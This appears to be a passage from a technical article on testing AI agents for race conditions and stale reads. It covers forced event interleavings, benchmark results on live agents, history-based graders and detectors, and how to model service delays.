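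These counts assume that each agent's steps are known in advance. A live agent may change its plan when an earlier event changes, so a search can't reorder a recorded run and keep all the old responses. Instead, it can save the environment's state and the agents' conversations just before a choice between events, try a different event, and query the models again only where their prompts have changed.

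### Benchmarks that already control an interleaving

Some agent benchmarks from 2026 force one particular order of events instead of searching through many. The test environment in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* has a "barrier mode" in which a rival program changes the data at the most dangerous moment. One method it tests reads a record, checks that the action is safe and then writes without checking again. When the rival's change was forced into the gap between the check and the write, 45.5% of decisions led to an unsafe write, the same as with no check at all. When up to 16 rival programs made changes at random times, the figure was at most 0.2% because the gap was so short, so a test with random timing could easily have made the method look safe.

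The 45.5% depends on the share of harmful changes the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how often the error would happen in use. The barrier tests used scripted actions, so they measure the safeguards and not how live agents react.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests live agents. In one task, an agent booking a clinic appointment is shown its location, which then changes once when the agent sends a booking request. Before testing a model, EnvOS checks that the change happens at the right moment, alters nothing else and leaves the task solvable. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, 2 of 16 when it showed a reminder and a link to the original record, and 15 of 16 when it showed the current location.

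In a second task, where a policy limit changes before the agent approves an insurance claim, Claude Opus 5 checked again without being prompted and succeeded in all 10 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10 runs without help and 9 of 10 when the approval page showed the current policy. A fixed interleaving makes agents face the same change, but the result can still depend on what the interface shows. Neither benchmark searches the possible orders of two live agents' steps.

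### Checking the history

After a run, the grader has the effect ledger and a history of what each agent read and wrote. People who test real databases often have less information. A talk at Deconstruct, a software conference, says their checkers leave a timed-out operation open indefinitely because it might still take effect weeks later. A simulated world records whether the operation took effect. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) similarly argues for checking a database from the inside, since some errors aren't visible through its ordinary interface.

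The grader should first count the effects, because a serializability check won't catch a single agent that charges a customer twice. It can then check whether the run is serializable by looking for dependencies that form a loop. If it finds one, the final state may still be correct by coincidence, so the grader can compare that state with the result of each allowed serial order. The loop check should come before this comparison because ten agents can have 3,628,800 serial orders. If one agent finished before another started, the grader should normally allow only the order in which they ran.

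The expected results should come from the task's rules or from reference solutions, because agents behave randomly and rerunning them could give a different answer each time. *S-Bus* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, shows why the definition of an error matters. Earlier drafts defined a race as anything that leads outside every "valid goal trajectory", and reviewers objected that this was circular. The final version defines a race from the history alone. A race occurs when two agents read the same version of a record and both save changes based on it, without the later one rereading the record first.

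Khan's detectors apply the same approach to four kinds of error. Operation i is a "stale generation" if another agent's operation j changes something that i has read before i writes:

read time of i < write time of j < write time of i

The value i read must also differ from the value j wrote. The other three errors are calling a tool that has disappeared since the agent chose it, keeping work that depends on another operation's cancelled work, and producing effects in the wrong order.

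Khan used Verus, a tool for proving properties of programs, to show that each detector raises an alarm exactly when a history fits its formal definition. One detector, for cancelled work, has a broader definition than the error it is meant to find. When the history doesn't record which operations were cancelled, this detector also flags starting values that no agent wrote. Recording those values as writes at the start removes these false alarms.

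The proofs don't establish that every alarm is a harmful mistake. Suppose one agent reads a price and writes a report while another changes the price. The detector raises an alarm, but the run is serializable, because the first agent could have finished its report before the price changed. When Khan tested whether agents would have decided differently with the new value, the share that changed their decision ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the agent's role. The detectors are therefore more useful for finding runs to examine than for assigning final grades.

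They also depend on what the environment records as a read. In the faulty-copy case, the detector would raise an alarm if the environment recorded that the repair agent had read the whole list of deployments. It would miss the error if the environment recorded reads of only the three faulty deployments, because the release agent changed none of them. FoundationDB avoids this gap by recording the whole range of keys that a transaction searched, including parts where it found nothing.

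Graders also need testing. Kadu and colleagues tested their grader on deliberately corrupted records of runs. The grader accepted none of the 26 records in one set as clean, but it caught only 25 of 39 in another set from an outside source. Simple log checks caught 4 of those 39. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends planting changes in the software until the tests catch every one, and confirming that three runs produce byte-identical records before relying on them.

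### Where the delays come from

A seed makes delays repeatable but not realistic. *FoundationDB* reports that in one production cluster, the maximum lag between storing a write and making it available to reads stayed below 208.6 milliseconds 99.9% of the time. Limbo's email folder can lag by 2 minutes. Both delays may be reasonable for their kind of service, but an agent that checks after ten seconds would nearly always find its write in the FoundationDB cluster and could easily miss it in Limbo's folder.

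Designers should measure each kind of service separately and record more than the average, because duplicates often come from the slowest requests. They also need to measure when writes take effect, which a client's log of response times doesn't show. Delays often occur together, since an overloaded service slows many calls at once. The environment can therefore draw the start and length of an outage once for the whole service, and draw each call's delay from a slower distribution while the outage lasts.

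The purpose of the test determines how accurate the delays need to be. To find out whether an agent can charge a customer twice, a designer can make rare delays common, as FoundationDB's developers do. The designer needs to know how often those delays really occur to predict how often double charges will happen. Without such data, the results should cover a range of delays, as Li's tests of waiting do, so that a developer can look up the result for the service the agent will use.
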